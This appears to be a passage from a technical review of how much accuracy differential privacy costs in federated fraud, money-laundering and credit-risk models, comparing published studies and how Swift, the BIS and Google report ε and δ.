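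Clipping also undoes much of the weighting. Multiplying a fraud's gradient by 199 changes nothing if clipping already cuts it to C. In the example where the model settled on a fraud probability of 0.055%, heavier weights on frauds would not change that probability. Giving legitimate payments a weight of about one ninth would bring it back to 0.5%, but the signal from those payments would then be weaker against the same noise.

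Rosenblatt and colleagues compared four private methods on eight public datasets with 8.6 to 130 common cases for each rare one, at values of ε from 0.05 to 5. A transformer (a type of neural network) trained with DP-SGD and class weights came last on seven of eight measures. The datasets had at most 11,183 records, and the researchers did not tune the private models, so a large bank could expect better results. Weighted logistic regression, with noise added to its loss function instead of its gradients, caught the largest share of rare cases.

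The training algorithm also affects how much accuracy is lost. Adam, a popular alternative to plain gradient descent, takes larger steps for parameters whose gradients are usually small, which helps with rare classes. Privacy noise makes all gradients similar in size and cancels this advantage. Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, restored it by subtracting the noise's known variance. In a synthetic test with 255 classes, plain private gradient descent got none of the training examples right in classes with 128 examples each, while ordinary private Adam got 36% right and the corrected version 47%. In classes with eight examples, even the corrected version got only 9.5% right.

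The noise can also vary between institutions. *HiFraud* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts it to how rare fraud is at each one, and reports 23% better detection of rare fraud types than with uniform noise. Institutions that get less noise also get a weaker guarantee. The noise level can reveal how much fraud a bank has, unless the bank sets the level from public or already protected figures.

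A bank can use less noise for the same ε by training on a random sample of payments, but the model may then catch fewer frauds. In *The Impact of Subsampling on Differentially Private Fraud Detection*, van Wassenaar (2026) tested this on 284,807 card payments, 492 of them fraudulent. At small ε, some sampling rates improved a summary measure of precision and recall, but at most values of ε the models caught fewer frauds because sampling discards rare cases as well as common ones.

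### Noise shared under secure aggregation

If five equal banks each add their own noise, the average model has 45% of the error that one bank would face alone, compared with 20% if they share one dose of noise under secure aggregation. But shared noise is harder to arrange for a transaction-level guarantee than for a bank-level one. Clipping limits a payment's effect on one sum of gradients, but not on the result of thousands of local steps. The banks would therefore have to combine their gradients securely after every step, or 312,500 times in the worked run. Training on all payments at every step would need only 100 secure sums, so large batches make shared noise more practical.

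### Boosted trees

Many banks use gradient-boosted decision trees rather than neural networks for tables of payments or loans. *Geodesic-SVDD Latent Mixup for One-Shot Distributed Tabular Learning* (2026) describes these trees as the dominant method when all the data are in one place. A decision tree sorts payments into groups, called leaves, with questions such as "is the account less than a day old?", and gives each leaf a score. Boosting builds the trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

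To choose the questions and scores, the algorithm mainly needs totals, such as the sum of p − y over all payments in a possible group. Banks can compute these totals on their own data, add noise and combine them. Maddock and colleagues developed this approach in *Federated Boosted Decision Trees with Differential Privacy* (2022).

Trees avoid some of DP-SGD's problems. Since p − y always lies between −1 and 1, the banks don't need clipping and avoid the bias it causes. Each payment falls into only one leaf per tree, so adding leaves doesn't increase the noise in each total, but each leaf then holds fewer payments.

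Using the data to choose the questions requires much more noise, though. Suppose the banks build 100 trees with four levels of questions from 20 features. If they publish noisy totals for every feature at every level, each payment enters 20 × 4 × 100, or 8,000, totals. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise in each total then needs a standard deviation of √8,000/0.268, or 334. If they pick the questions at random, without looking at the data, they need noisy totals only for the leaves. Each payment enters 100 of these, and the standard deviation falls to 37. But random questions make each tree less useful, and the noise is still too large to detect 20 frauds in a leaf.

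Federated tree models also leak training data when they are trained without noise. *TimberStrike* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs this data. *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees* (2025) develops a differentially private way to train boosted trees across banks that hold different information about the same customers.

Federated learning can reduce the accuracy of tree models more than that of neural networks when participants' data differ greatly. *Geodesic-SVDD Latent Mixup* reports an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76 for federated tree ensembles on a tabular dataset of forest types, compared with 0.91 for its own method.

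A bank can also train ordinary boosted trees on private synthetic data, which avoids adding noise to the trees themselves. In Rosenblatt and colleagues' comparison, a method that did this with equal numbers of rare and common cases ranked first on seven of the eight measures. However, it was slow, and it works only for tables with few columns.

### Joining a federation or training alone

A bank that trains alone and keeps the model to itself may decide that it needs no noise. If it joins a federation, its model learns from the other banks' data too, but the bank must accept noise. The better choice depends on how many fraud cases its own data contains and how the banks add the noise.

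A simplified version of the problem shows the trade. Suppose five similar banks each have 1,000 frauds and want to learn the average of 20 features over all frauds of this kind. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 and the banks limit its values to ±3. The number of frauds is public, and the guarantee covers one payment at δ = 0.00001. The table gives the typical error in each average:

| Option | ε = 1 | ε = 4.38 |
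|---|---|---|
| Train alone, no noise | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Train alone, with noise | 0.105 | 0.041 |
| Join, each bank adds its own noise | 0.047 | 0.019 |
| Join, banks share the noise | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| Join, no noise | 0.014 | 0.014 |

At ε = 1, joining with separate noise is worse than training alone without noise. A bank would need about 2,500 frauds for joining to be better, or about 500 with shared noise. At ε = 4.38, joining is better with either kind of noise. If a bank would have to add noise even when training alone, for example because it sells the model, joining is better in every case. Liu, Hu and colleagues' result on road sensors fits this pattern.

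The example assumes that all five banks see the same kinds of fraud, which understates the benefit of joining. A bank that has never seen a type of fraud cannot learn to detect it alone, however little noise it adds. In Roth and colleagues' simulation, joining raised mean F1 by 0.26, mostly because of such types, so noise could lower the shared model's mean F1 by that much before the average bank did better alone. A large bank that has seen thousands of examples of every type has much less to gain, although the smaller banks depend most on its data.

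## How much accuracy has noise cost in financial experiments?

The clearest measurement comes from Roth and colleagues, who trained a shared fraud model across five simulated banks. Protecting each payment at ε = 10 lowered the model's F1 score from 0.920 to 0.879, and ε = 1 lowered it to 0.791. Other financial experiments report anything from a tiny loss to a model that learned almost nothing. Few state the ε they used, and several used data that probably make fraud easier to find than it is in practice.

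### Five simulated banks at three values of epsilon

Each bank ran DP-SGD for 100 rounds, making one pass over its own payments in each round. The sample code sets the clipping norm to 1 and δ to 0.00001. Roth and colleagues scored the model on how well it separated each of the four fraud types from legitimate payments, then averaged the scores across types and banks.

| Training | Mean F1 after 100 rounds | Loss |
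|---|---|---|
| Federated, no noise | 0.920 | – |
| Federated, ε = 50 | 0.889 | 0.031 |
| Federated, ε = 10 | 0.879 | 0.041 |
| Federated, ε = 1 | 0.791 | 0.129 |

Even at ε = 1, the shared model scored about 0.15 higher than banks training alone without noise (0.643), but well below a model trained on pooled data (0.925). The banks training alone ran for only 20 rounds, but more training would probably not have closed the gap, because each bank's data lacked some types of fraud altogether.

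The loss at ε = 1 might be smaller in a shorter run. Without noise, the models stabilised within three to five rounds and gained little after the tenth, yet the private runs lasted 100 rounds. A 20-round run could meet the same privacy target with less noise. But noisy training often needs more steps, and Roth and colleagues did not report private runs of different lengths.

These values of ε protect one payment, and nobody has measured what a customer-level ε of 1 would cost on this data.

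### Why ε = 50 costs nearly as much as ε = 10

The accuracy loss at ε = 50 was already three quarters of the loss at ε = 10, even though an ε of 50 gives no real protection.

Clipping is a likely cause, although this is an inference. DP-SGD uses the same clipping threshold whatever the target ε, so raising ε to 50 reduces the noise but not any bias from clipping.

The noise at ε = 50 is also larger than you might expect for such a weak guarantee. For the worked example of 100 passes over 200,000 payments, which has nearly the same settings, a Rényi accountant gives a σ of roughly 0.35 for ε = 50, 0.48 for ε = 10 and 1.0 for ε = 1. Relaxing ε from 10 to 50 removes only about a quarter of the noise.

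The measured losses roughly fit a simple formula in which clipping lowers F1 by a fixed 0.015 and noise lowers it by a further 0.114 × σ². The formula predicts losses of 0.029, 0.041 and 0.129, all within 0.002 of the measured ones. If it is right, clipping explains about half of the loss at ε = 50 but only a ninth at ε = 1. However, three points cannot establish a formula with two adjustable numbers, and the σ values are estimates. A run with clipping and no noise would measure the effect of clipping directly, but Roth and colleagues did not report one.

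A bank that chose ε = 50 over ε = 10 would gain only 0.010 in F1 and give up whatever protection the tighter guarantee offered. Going from ε = 10 to ε = 1 lowers F1 by nearly nine times as much, but the resulting guarantee meaningfully limits what an observer can learn.

### What the loss means in missed frauds and false alarms

If a bank has 200,000 payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its model's precision and recall are both 0.92 without noise, the model flags 1,000 payments. Of these, 920 are frauds and 80 are false alarms. The model misses the other 80 frauds.

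A drop in F1 score can come from lower precision, lower recall or both, so the table covers three cases. In the first, precision and recall fall equally. In the other two, the bank adjusts its alert threshold to keep one of them at 0.92.

| Model | Both fall equally | Recall stays at 0.92 | Precision stays at 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 80 missed, 80 false alarms | 80 missed, 80 false alarms | 80 missed, 80 false alarms |
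| ε = 50 | 111 missed, 111 false alarms | 80 missed, 150 false alarms | 140 missed, 75 false alarms |
| ε = 10 | 121 missed, 121 false alarms | 80 missed, 173 false alarms | 159 missed, 73 false alarms |
| ε = 1 | 209 missed, 209 false alarms | 80 missed, 406 false alarms | 306 missed, 60 false alarms |

For a bank with 20 million payments a month and the same fraud rate, ε = 10 would mean about 4,100 more missed frauds and 4,100 more false alarms a month if precision and recall fell equally. Real fraud models usually have much lower precision than 0.92, so these counts illustrate the scale of the effect and don't predict the results at a particular bank.

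Part of the loss may come from the cut-off for flagging fraud. Roth and colleagues counted a payment as flagged when the model's output for fraud was higher than its output for legitimate payments, which is equivalent to a fixed cut-off of 50%. Clipping tends to lower the predicted probability of rare frauds, so a private model with that cut-off may flag too few payments. Lowering the cut-off might recover some F1. Precision–recall curves would show whether it does, but Roth and colleagues published them only for the models without noise and gave only F1 scores for the private ones.

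### DPxFin and the simulated laundering data

In *DPxFin*, Kanagavelu, Nepal and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the accuracy lost to noise by giving some participants less of it. After each round, the server measures how far each participant's update lies from the average. In the next round, the closest 30% of participants use a fifth of the standard noise, the next 20% use half, and the rest use the full amount. The server also gives the closest updates more weight in the shared model.

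The test used a simulated set of about 5 million transactions, roughly 5,000 of which were money laundering. At σ = 1, accuracy on held-out records was as follows:

| Participants | No noise | Fixed noise | DPxFin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, similar data | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 5, dissimilar data | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 15, similar data | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 15, dissimilar data | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

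DPxFin recovers 0.01 or 0.02 of accuracy but gives the favoured participants weaker privacy. At a fifth of the noise (σ = 0.2), ε for a single release at δ = 0.00001 rises from 4.38 to about 33. Kanagavelu and colleagues state σ but not ε, so their scores don't show how much accuracy is lost at a given level of protection. They also leave unclear whether the privacy guarantee covers a bank or a single record. Their equations clip and add noise to a participant's whole update, which would protect a bank, but their client algorithm runs DP-SGD, which would protect a record.

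The formula also gives a weight of zero to the participant farthest from the average, so the server ignores that participant's update in that round. This is a drawback for banks because a bank that sees unusual types of fraud is likely to be the farthest, and those types are the main reason the others would want its help.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. Kanagavelu and colleagues used SMOTE to add artificial laundering records, enlarging the table to more than 7.5 million records, and then describe setting aside 20% of those records for testing. If so, about a third of the test set is artificial, and many test records would be near copies of training records, because the average real laundering transaction gave rise to about 500 artificial ones. The enlargement also undermines any record-level privacy guarantee, since each real laundering transaction would influence about 1,000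 rows.

The F1 scores don't help, because they seem to cover both classes. Recall equals accuracy in every row of their results, as happens when software weights the recall for legitimate and laundering transactions by the number of each. *Pricing Cross-Bank Context in Federated Anti-Money Laundering* (Losavio, Fenoglio et al., 2026) used the same simulated transactions, but split them by date, kept the original share of laundering and computed F1 on laundering alone. A federated method that also uses the network of payments between accounts scored 0.653 with the banks divided among 4 participants and 0.514 with 32. The score for plain federated averaging, which ignored payments between participants, fell towards zero as the number of participants grew. These scores were well below 0.94 even without noise, so the 0.94 on the enlarged data is weak evidence of how well a private model would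 catch laundering.

Kanagavelu and colleagues also ran the TabLeak attack on DPxFin. With batches of 64 records, it correctly reconstructed 92.9% of the data from federated averaging without noise and 58.5% from DPxFin. They do not report how much of the data could be reconstructed by guessing. On census records, guessing had been right 58.0% of the time with batches of 32. The rate for these transactions could be higher or lower, since some fields, such as the year and month, are probably easy to guess. They also did not run the attack against fixed noise, the simpler method DPxFin is meant to improve on, so the test does not show whether DPxFin protects records as well as that method does.

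### The UK–US prize data

In the financial-crime track of the UK–US Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges, entrants had to detect anomalous transactions using data split between a payment network and its banks, without any party revealing its data. The network held the transactions, while each bank held details of its own accounts, including a flag for suspicious ones. Swift, the interbank messaging network, supplied synthetic payments for the challenge.

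*Starlit* (Abadi, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint first-prize winner. Each bank applies randomised response to its account flags, so it sometimes reports a clean account as suspicious or the reverse. A separate party collects the noisy flags, and the payment network trains boosted trees with that party using encrypted gradients. With δ = 0, ε limits what anyone can learn about one flag, but it gives no guarantee about what the finished model reveals about the transactions.

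They measured performance by AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. It summarises precision at every level of recall, so it does not depend on an alert threshold, and a perfect model scores 1. When they plotted AUPRC against ε, randomised response did better than adding Laplace noise (a sharply peaked alternative to Gaussian noise) and rounding. Turning clean flags into suspicious ones did the most damage.

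Flags collected through randomised response help the model only if the false ones don't outnumber the true ones too heavily. Suppose the banks hold 500,000 accounts and have flagged 1% of them. At ε = 1, randomised response reports the wrong flag 26.9% of the time, so the collector receives about 133,000 false flags and 3,700 true ones. At ε = 3, it receives about 23,500 false and 4,800 true. Even at ε = 5, 40% of the flags it receives are false.

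Settings unrelated to privacy also made a large difference. The AUPRC was 0.47 with trees three questions deep, trained on a 40% sample of the payments, and 0.65 with trees five deep. Abadi, Doyle and colleagues did not try to tune the model for accuracy, so a comparison between two prize entries could easily reflect the choice of trees instead of the accuracy lost to privacy.

Rival designs added noise elsewhere or relied more on cryptography. IBM's entry, by Kadhe and colleagues, combined differential privacy with secure computation and fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a party calculate on data it cannot read. Khan and colleagues review one design that used only the receiving account's flag and another that added Gaussian noise to account information but gave no formal guarantee for it.

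### How much protection Fed-RD's scores represent

Khan and colleagues tested their system, Fed-RD, on about 5 million of the synthetic Swift payments, with the accounts spread over 16 banks. About one payment in 950 was anomalous. The payment network and the two banks involved each turn their information about a transaction into a list of 64 numbers, and the party that holds the fraud labels combines the lists into a prediction. In one version, each party adds Gaussian noise before the lists are joined end to end. The other version reveals only a noisy sum of the lists.

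| Noise setting β (smaller means more noise) | AUPRC, lists joined | AUPRC, lists summed |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Boosted trees trained on the transactions alone scored 0.60, so adding the banks' account information raised the score by more than the noise lowered it. Khan and colleagues conclude that a model can perform well under strong privacy guarantees.

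They report β but not ε, and the ε implied by their own formula is much less reassuring. For the joined lists at β = 0.10, the noise on each number has a standard deviation of 2.5. The formula in their appendix gives a Rényi privacy loss of 64α/2.5², or 10.24α, each time training uses a transaction, where α is the order of the Rényi measure. A single use converts to an ε of about 32 at δ = 0.00001. This version needed 120 passes over the data to reach an AUPRC of 0.70, which raises the loss to about 1,229α and ε to about 1,470. With an ε that large, the formal guarantee gives essentially no protection, even at the highest noise level they tested.

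The ε of 1,470 is so large because each transaction's 64 numbers arrive separately on every pass, protected only by their own noise, whereas DP-SGD hides each gradient in a batch's sum. An attacker might learn far less than this ε permits, but Khan and colleagues did not run an attack.

### Sharing a count instead of a list of numbers

When two banks' customers pay each other, both banks record the payment, but neither sees the rest of the other customer's transactions. Losavio and colleagues compared sharing a noisy learned summary of each account, which is a list of numbers, with sharing just a noisy count of its transactions.

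The experiments used small simulated tasks. Each example had one visible payment and 16 accounts at other banks, with at most 80 transactions per account. In one setting, sharing the learned summaries without noise raised AUPRC by 0.147. With noise, sharing did worse than using only what each bank already saw, even though the worst-case ε was still about 195.

Counts held up far better under noise. They raised AUPRC by 0.047 without noise, by 0.042 at ε = 0.1, and still by 0.004 at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 28, which is large for a count of at most 80. The counts probably remain useful because the model uses 16 of them at once and part of the noise cancels out.

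The two results use different tasks and definitions of neighbouring data, so their ε values are not directly comparable. The guarantee for the counts covers one hidden transaction in one release, and three releases would triple ε. It also does not cover the model updates, which would need their own noise. Still, the contrast agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which every extra number a bank reveals needs its own noise.

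### Predicting when borrowers default

In *FSL-BDP*, Amed, Sen and Banerjee (2026) trained credit-scoring models to predict when loans would default, using real records from the American lender LendingClub, the US Small Business Administration (SBA) and the European lender Bondora. They treated each US state, or each country for Bondora, as one participant. Each participant ran DP-SGD on its own loans, so the unit of privacy was one loan.

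They scored the models by the C-index, which compares each borrower who defaults with borrowers still repaying at that moment. It is the share of these pairs in which the model rated the defaulter as the greater risk, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Loans | Participants | No noise | With DP-SGD | Share of the skill above chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LendingClub | 27 | 0.667 | 0.633 | 20% |
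| SBA | 32 | 0.738 | 0.699 | 16% |
| Bondora | 3 | 0.602 | 0.576 | 25% |

The drop of 0.034 on LendingClub loans is large relative to the model's predictive skill, which was low even without noise. Scores varied between runs by about 0.01 for LendingClub and up to about 0.05 for the others, so only the LendingClub drop is clearly larger than chance variation. On SBA loans from later years than the training data, the score fell by more, from 0.631 to 0.576.

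Amed and colleagues set δ to 0.00001 and tried values of ε from 0.5 to 10, but they don't state which ε produced these scores. A reader therefore cannot tell whether the model lost a fifth of its skill under strong or weak privacy protection.

Bayesian differential privacy, the paper's preferred method, scored 0.638, 0.704 and 0.582 on the three datasets. Its gain of about 0.005 over DP-SGD is smaller than the variation between runs. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it assumes that records come from a known distribution and so protects a typical borrower better than an unusual one. It defines δ as the chance that the privacy loss exceeds ε, a definition that researchers had dropped for standard differential privacy.

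With noise, the federated LendingClub model (0.633) did better than a model trained on the pooled loans (0.610), although pooling normally makes it easier to hide one record. Training in small batches of 32 loans leaves a lot of noise in each step, and averaging 27 separately trained models probably cancelled some of it.

### Noise without a calculated epsilon

*Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (Noseda, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which noise overwhelmed training. The model predicted whether the next day's volatility on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, would be high or low. The training data covered roughly 1,800 trading days, split randomly and equally among three participants. Both outcomes were about equally common, so guessing would be right half the time.

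In an experiment by Noseda and colleagues, federated training without noise reached 71.6% accuracy, against 71.0% for the average participant training alone. Adding noise to the updates cut accuracy to 58.1%, much worse than training alone, and the learning curves stayed close to guessing throughout. The researchers chose a high noise level to demonstrate the danger of adding noise, and they did not calculate ε or δ.

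The failure is expected from the arithmetic for whole banks. The experiment clipped each participant's entire update and added noise to it, and three participants are far too few to average that noise away. The result therefore doesn't show that DP-SGD on individual records would fail on this task. The prices were also public, so there was no customer data to protect.

A method can report high accuracy because it removes the noise it adds. *FinGraphFL* (Xia and Saha, 2025) reports accuracy of 0.978 and 0.984 on two public fraud datasets and describes its method as differentially private. Participants add reversible Laplace noise to their gradients, and the method removes it before averaging. If a server can recover the gradients, they were never protected from that server, so these results don't show that differential privacy is possible with little loss of accuracy.

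### The results side by side

| Study | Data | Unit | ε | δ | Metric | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | Simulated payments, 5 banks | One payment | 50, 10 and 1 | 0.00001 | F1, from 0.920 | 0.031, 0.041 and 0.129 |
| Kanagavelu and colleagues | Simulated transactions enlarged with SMOTE, 5 similar participants | Unclear | Not stated (σ = 1) | Not stated | Accuracy, from 0.94 | 0.05 with fixed noise, 0.03 with DPxFin |
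| Abadi, Doyle and colleagues | Synthetic Swift payments and account flags | One account flag | A range | 0 | AUPRC | Plotted as a curve |
| Khan and colleagues | Synthetic Swift payments, 16 banks | One transaction | Not stated; about 1,470 by their formula | 0.00001 in that calculation | AUPRC, from 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Losavio and colleagues | Small simulated tasks, counts only | One hidden transaction | 0.1 per release | 0 | Gain in AUPRC, from 0.047 | 0.005 |
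| Amed and colleagues | Real loans, 3 datasets | One loan | Between 0.5 and 10 | 0.00001 | C-index, from 0.667, 0.738 and 0.602 | 0.034, 0.039 and 0.026 |
| Noseda and colleagues | Real share-index prices, 3 participants | One participant | Not calculated | Not calculated | Accuracy, from 0.716 | 0.135 |

Only the three results in the first row can be used to compare values of ε, because nothing else in that experiment changed. No two studies in the table have the same data, unit, ε and metric. A loss of 0.05 in accuracy on data enlarged with SMOTE is probably much milder than a loss of 0.041 in F1 on rare fraud. The two studies of Swift payments seem the most comparable, since both use AUPRC on the same kind of data, but one protects account flags and the other protects lists of numbers computed from transactions.

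Synthetic data can show that a training method works and how its score changes with ε under fixed conditions. They are much less informative about how much accuracy a bank should expect to lose, because the people who make the data decide how easy fraud is to find. In Roth and colleagues' data, legitimate accounts were at least 12 weeks old, while accounts in the "new account" fraud were less than six hours old. Legitimate accounts had also been active in the past week, while those in the dormant-account fraud had been idle for at least 90 days. A single threshold separates each of these frauds from normal payments, apart from some labels that the researchers changed on purpose, and noise is less likely to hide such a clear signal than a subtle one.

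Roth and colleagues' results also don't show how noise would affect the detection of a new scam with a handful of known examples, because the five banks had about 5,500 frauds of four types between them, or nearly 1,400 per type on average. They acknowledge other gaps, including criminals who adapt to the model, patterns that change over time and cases where nobody is sure whether a payment was fraudulent.

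Simulated payments also provide little evidence of how much accuracy a bank loses by protecting customers. The generator invents a payer and a payee for each record and gives them no earlier payments in the table, so the data contain no regular customers with dozens of similar payments that a bank would have to hide together. Measuring that loss requires records that follow the same people over time.

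## What have banks put into use, and do they publish epsilon and delta?

Banks have so far tested federated fraud models mainly on artificial payment data. Swift, the interbank messaging network, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, have run prominent trials. Neither gave ε or δ when describing its data protections. Google, by contrast, publishes both for the language models in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

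### Swift's trials with 13 institutions

Swift (2024) announced two projects with its member banks in May 2024. One added an AI model to Payment Controls, a service that checks banks' payments for signs of fraud. The model learns from traffic that already crosses Swift's network, so it doesn't need federated learning. Swift launched the improved service in 2025. In the other, ten institutions, including Deutsche Bank, HSBC and BNY Mellon, set out to test federated learning.

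The group had grown to 13 institutions by September 2025, when Swift (2025) published results. The federated model, trained on ten million artificial transactions, was "twice as effective" at identifying known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. In a separate test, institutions checked intelligence about suspicious accounts with each other in real time.

Swift did not define "twice as effective" in its announcements. If the phrase means that the model caught twice as many frauds, the value of the result depends on how many false alarms it also raised, and Swift gave no figure for those. For comparison, federation raised the F1 score by a factor of 1.4 in Roth and colleagues' simulation.

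Swift said that "privacy-enhancing technologies" protected the data, but didn't name them or give ε or δ. The trial used artificial transactions with no customers behind them, so it could safely run without noise. If it did, the doubled detection rate doesn't reflect the accuracy that would be lost to noise on real data. In Roth and colleagues' simulation, protecting each payment at ε = 1 removed nearly half of what the banks had gained by training together.

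Swift (2025) refers readers to an eBook, *Fighting fraud through data collaboration*, for full results, and the eBook may describe the protections in more detail. Swift plans a second phase on real transactions after more institutions have joined. It gave no date, and no results from that phase appear to be public yet.

### Google Cloud's design for Swift

Dave and Santhanagopalan described the planned system in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech* (2024), nine months before Swift published its results. At that point, 12 institutions were due to take part. Swift runs the server and supplies a model already trained to spot unusual payments. The banks improve the model by federated learning on their own records, including past fraud labels.

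The server works inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data inside it. The design also includes secure aggregation. Dave and Santhanagopalan write that the server would learn the banks' fraud labels without knowing which bank each came from. This is loose, since the banks send model updates and a standard protocol reveals only the sum of those updates.

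Dave and Santhanagopalan don't mention differential privacy. Both protections they describe hide the updates from the server and its operator. If the second phase uses this design without adding noise, the participating banks could still run membership inference attacks on the finished model.

Swift also has a project with Microsoft. Microsoft's *Swift innovates with Azure confidential computing to help secure global financial transactions* describes an anomaly-detection model that uses federated learning and Microsoft's version of hardware isolation.

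### The BIS's Project Aurora

Project Aurora looked for money laundering in artificial payments between 29 financial institutions in six countries. The data covered more than 155,000 accounts, according to BIS's *Project Aurora Phase 2*. The researchers first tried to protect everything with homomorphic encryption, but the encrypted data were too large to process, even with up to 70 GB of memory, the BIS reported in *Project Aurora* (2023).

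They then combined encryption with local noise:

1. The institution calculates features for each person or firm, such as the number and value of their payments.
2. It adds random noise to these features.
3. It encrypts the person's or firm's identifier in a form that a central server can compare with other encrypted identifiers.
4. The server matches records that seem to belong to the same person or firm, and a model looks for laundering in the combined data.

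The project compared this kind of pooling with federated learning, and with rules that each institution applied alone:

| Arrangement | Launderers found | Cut in false alarms compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy data pooled within each country | About 60% | Close to that of the cross-border pool |
| Noisy data pooled across borders | About 75% | 80% |
| Noisy data pooled within each country, with federated learning between countries | About 70% | Close to that of the cross-border pool |
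| Federated learning between institutions | Slightly under 70% | 40% |

The BIS does not mention adding noise in the fully federated arrangement, yet that arrangement did worse than the cross-border pool, which had added noise. Launderers move money through accounts at several institutions. An institution that trains only on its own records cannot see those connections, so in this test seeing the whole network helped more than avoiding noise.

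The BIS gave no value of ε or δ in the chapter on these experiments or in the annex that explains the techniques. If the noise was slight, the pool may have performed well because it gave people little privacy.

Any ε for this design would need a stated unit. It could also grow quickly, because each feature adds to it and the BIS notes that institutions can repeat the process for new batches of data. If each of 20 features had ε = 0.5, the total ε would be up to 10 for one batch and up to 120 for twelve monthly batches.

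The BIS warned that attackers might reconstruct data from model updates in the federated arrangements. It suggested secure multi-party computation and secure aggregation as remedies, and called for more experiments. The first phase ended in 2023. For the second, the BIS plans a series of real-world proofs of concept, according to its project page, *Project Aurora*. In July 2025 it invited organisations to submit case studies for a workshop that October. The page listed no results from the second phase at that time.

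### What Google publishes about Gboard

Gboard uses small language models to predict the next word and correct typing. In 2022, Google's researchers trained the first of these models with a published ε, a model for Spanish in Spain with ε = 8.9. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reported more than 30 models with ε between 0.994 and 13.69, all at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. By July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that had trained on user data had a differential privacy guarantee, according to *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025).

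The unit of privacy is one phone, so ε covers everything that the phone contributes to a training run. The guarantee is much easier to achieve where many people use the language. McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, give the following figures for four models that Google launched:

| Model | Estimated number of phones | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
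| Portuguese in Brazil | 16.6 million | 1.23 |
| Indonesian | 8.9 million | 2.74 |
| Spanish in Spain | 4.2 million | 4.0 |
| Portuguese in Portugal | 0.83 million | 8.19 |

Population size explains much of the pattern, though the models also differ in other settings. With millions of phones available, each one rarely needs to take part. In Brazil, a run with almost the same ε as the launched model used each phone at most once in 2,000 rounds. The Portuguese model used some phones up to six times in 320 rounds. Google trained these models with DP-FTRL.

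Google also launched models with weaker guarantees. Its model for Spanish in Mexico has ε = 11.58, which allows an observer's odds to rise more than 100,000-fold.

McMahan, Xu and Zhang also note that their ε does not count the privacy loss from tuning the settings or from choosing the final model with tests on users, and that someone with two phones gets weaker protection if both take part. The guarantee covers only one training run, so the losses accumulate when Google trains a replacement on the same phones. Two runs at ε = 4 would have a combined ε of about 5.8, which readers could not calculate without the details Google published.

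The latest figures come from Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*. They trained an English model with a privacy budget of ρ = 0.215, about a third of the production model's 0.641, and users typed about as fast and changed its suggestions about as often. For Gaussian noise, ρ is half of μ². At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the new model's ε is about 4.1, compared with 7.5 for the old one. At the δ of 10⁻⁵ that Roth and colleagues used, the new model's ε would be about 2.7. This guarantee protects a whole phone's contribution, while the ε of 10 in the fraud simulation protects a single payment.

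Part of the improvement came from moving training from phones to Google's servers. Phones now encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments on those servers, where only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt it. With all the data available before training starts, Google can spread each phone's contributions evenly. For the English model, this cut the maximum number of times one phone could take part in 5,000 rounds from eight to three. At ρ = 0.232, the noise multiplier fell from 9.54 to 5.16.

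This differs from usual federated learning because the records leave the phones. Banks that adopted federated learning to keep customer records in-house might not be able to use this approach, even if they encrypted the records.

Google had already combined hardware isolation with noise to find new words for Gboard's dictionary, so it doesn't treat isolation as a substitute for differential privacy in its own product. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) gives an ε of ln 3, or about 1.1, for each phone each week, so one week's results can at most triple an observer's odds, apart from the slack δ. The paper doesn't state δ, although its type of algorithm needs one. Van Overveldt and Ramage also warn that attackers may be able to extract information from today's isolated environments through side channels, such as the timing of a computation.

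### How the systems compare

| System | Status | Data | Protections described | ε, δ and unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swift's federated trial | Results in 2025, second phase planned | Ten million artificial transactions, 13 institutions | Hardware isolation and secure aggregation in Google Cloud's design | None in Swift's announcements or Google Cloud's post |
| Project Aurora | First phase ended in 2023, second under way | Artificial payments, 29 institutions | Encrypted identifiers and local noise, or federated learning | None in the chapter and annex on privacy techniques |
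| Roth and colleagues' fraud model | Research | Artificial payments, 5 banks | DP-SGD | ε = 1, 10 and 50, δ = 0.00001, one payment |
| Gboard's language models | In use | Text typed on millions of phones | Noise, with secure aggregation or hardware isolation for some models | ε from 1.23 to 11.58 for the models McMahan, Xu and Zhang launched, δ = 10⁻¹⁰, one phone |

Roth and colleagues include researchers from BNY, which also took part in Swift's trials, so at least one bank in those trials has staff who know how to calculate and report ε.

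### Why banks might publish less

Banks cannot copy Google's unit of privacy, because there are too few banks to hide one bank's update among the others. Google typically combines updates from 6,500 phones in a round. With the same noise multiplier, 13 banks would add 500 times as much noise to each parameter of their average update, relative to the clipping norm.

But this doesn't explain the lack of an ε for single transactions. Ten million payments split evenly among 13 institutions come to about 770,000 each. If each institution made 20 passes over its payments in batches of 64 at σ = 1, the approximation by Bu and colleagues gives an ε of about 0.17 for one payment at δ = 0.00001. A customer with many payments would have a much larger ε.

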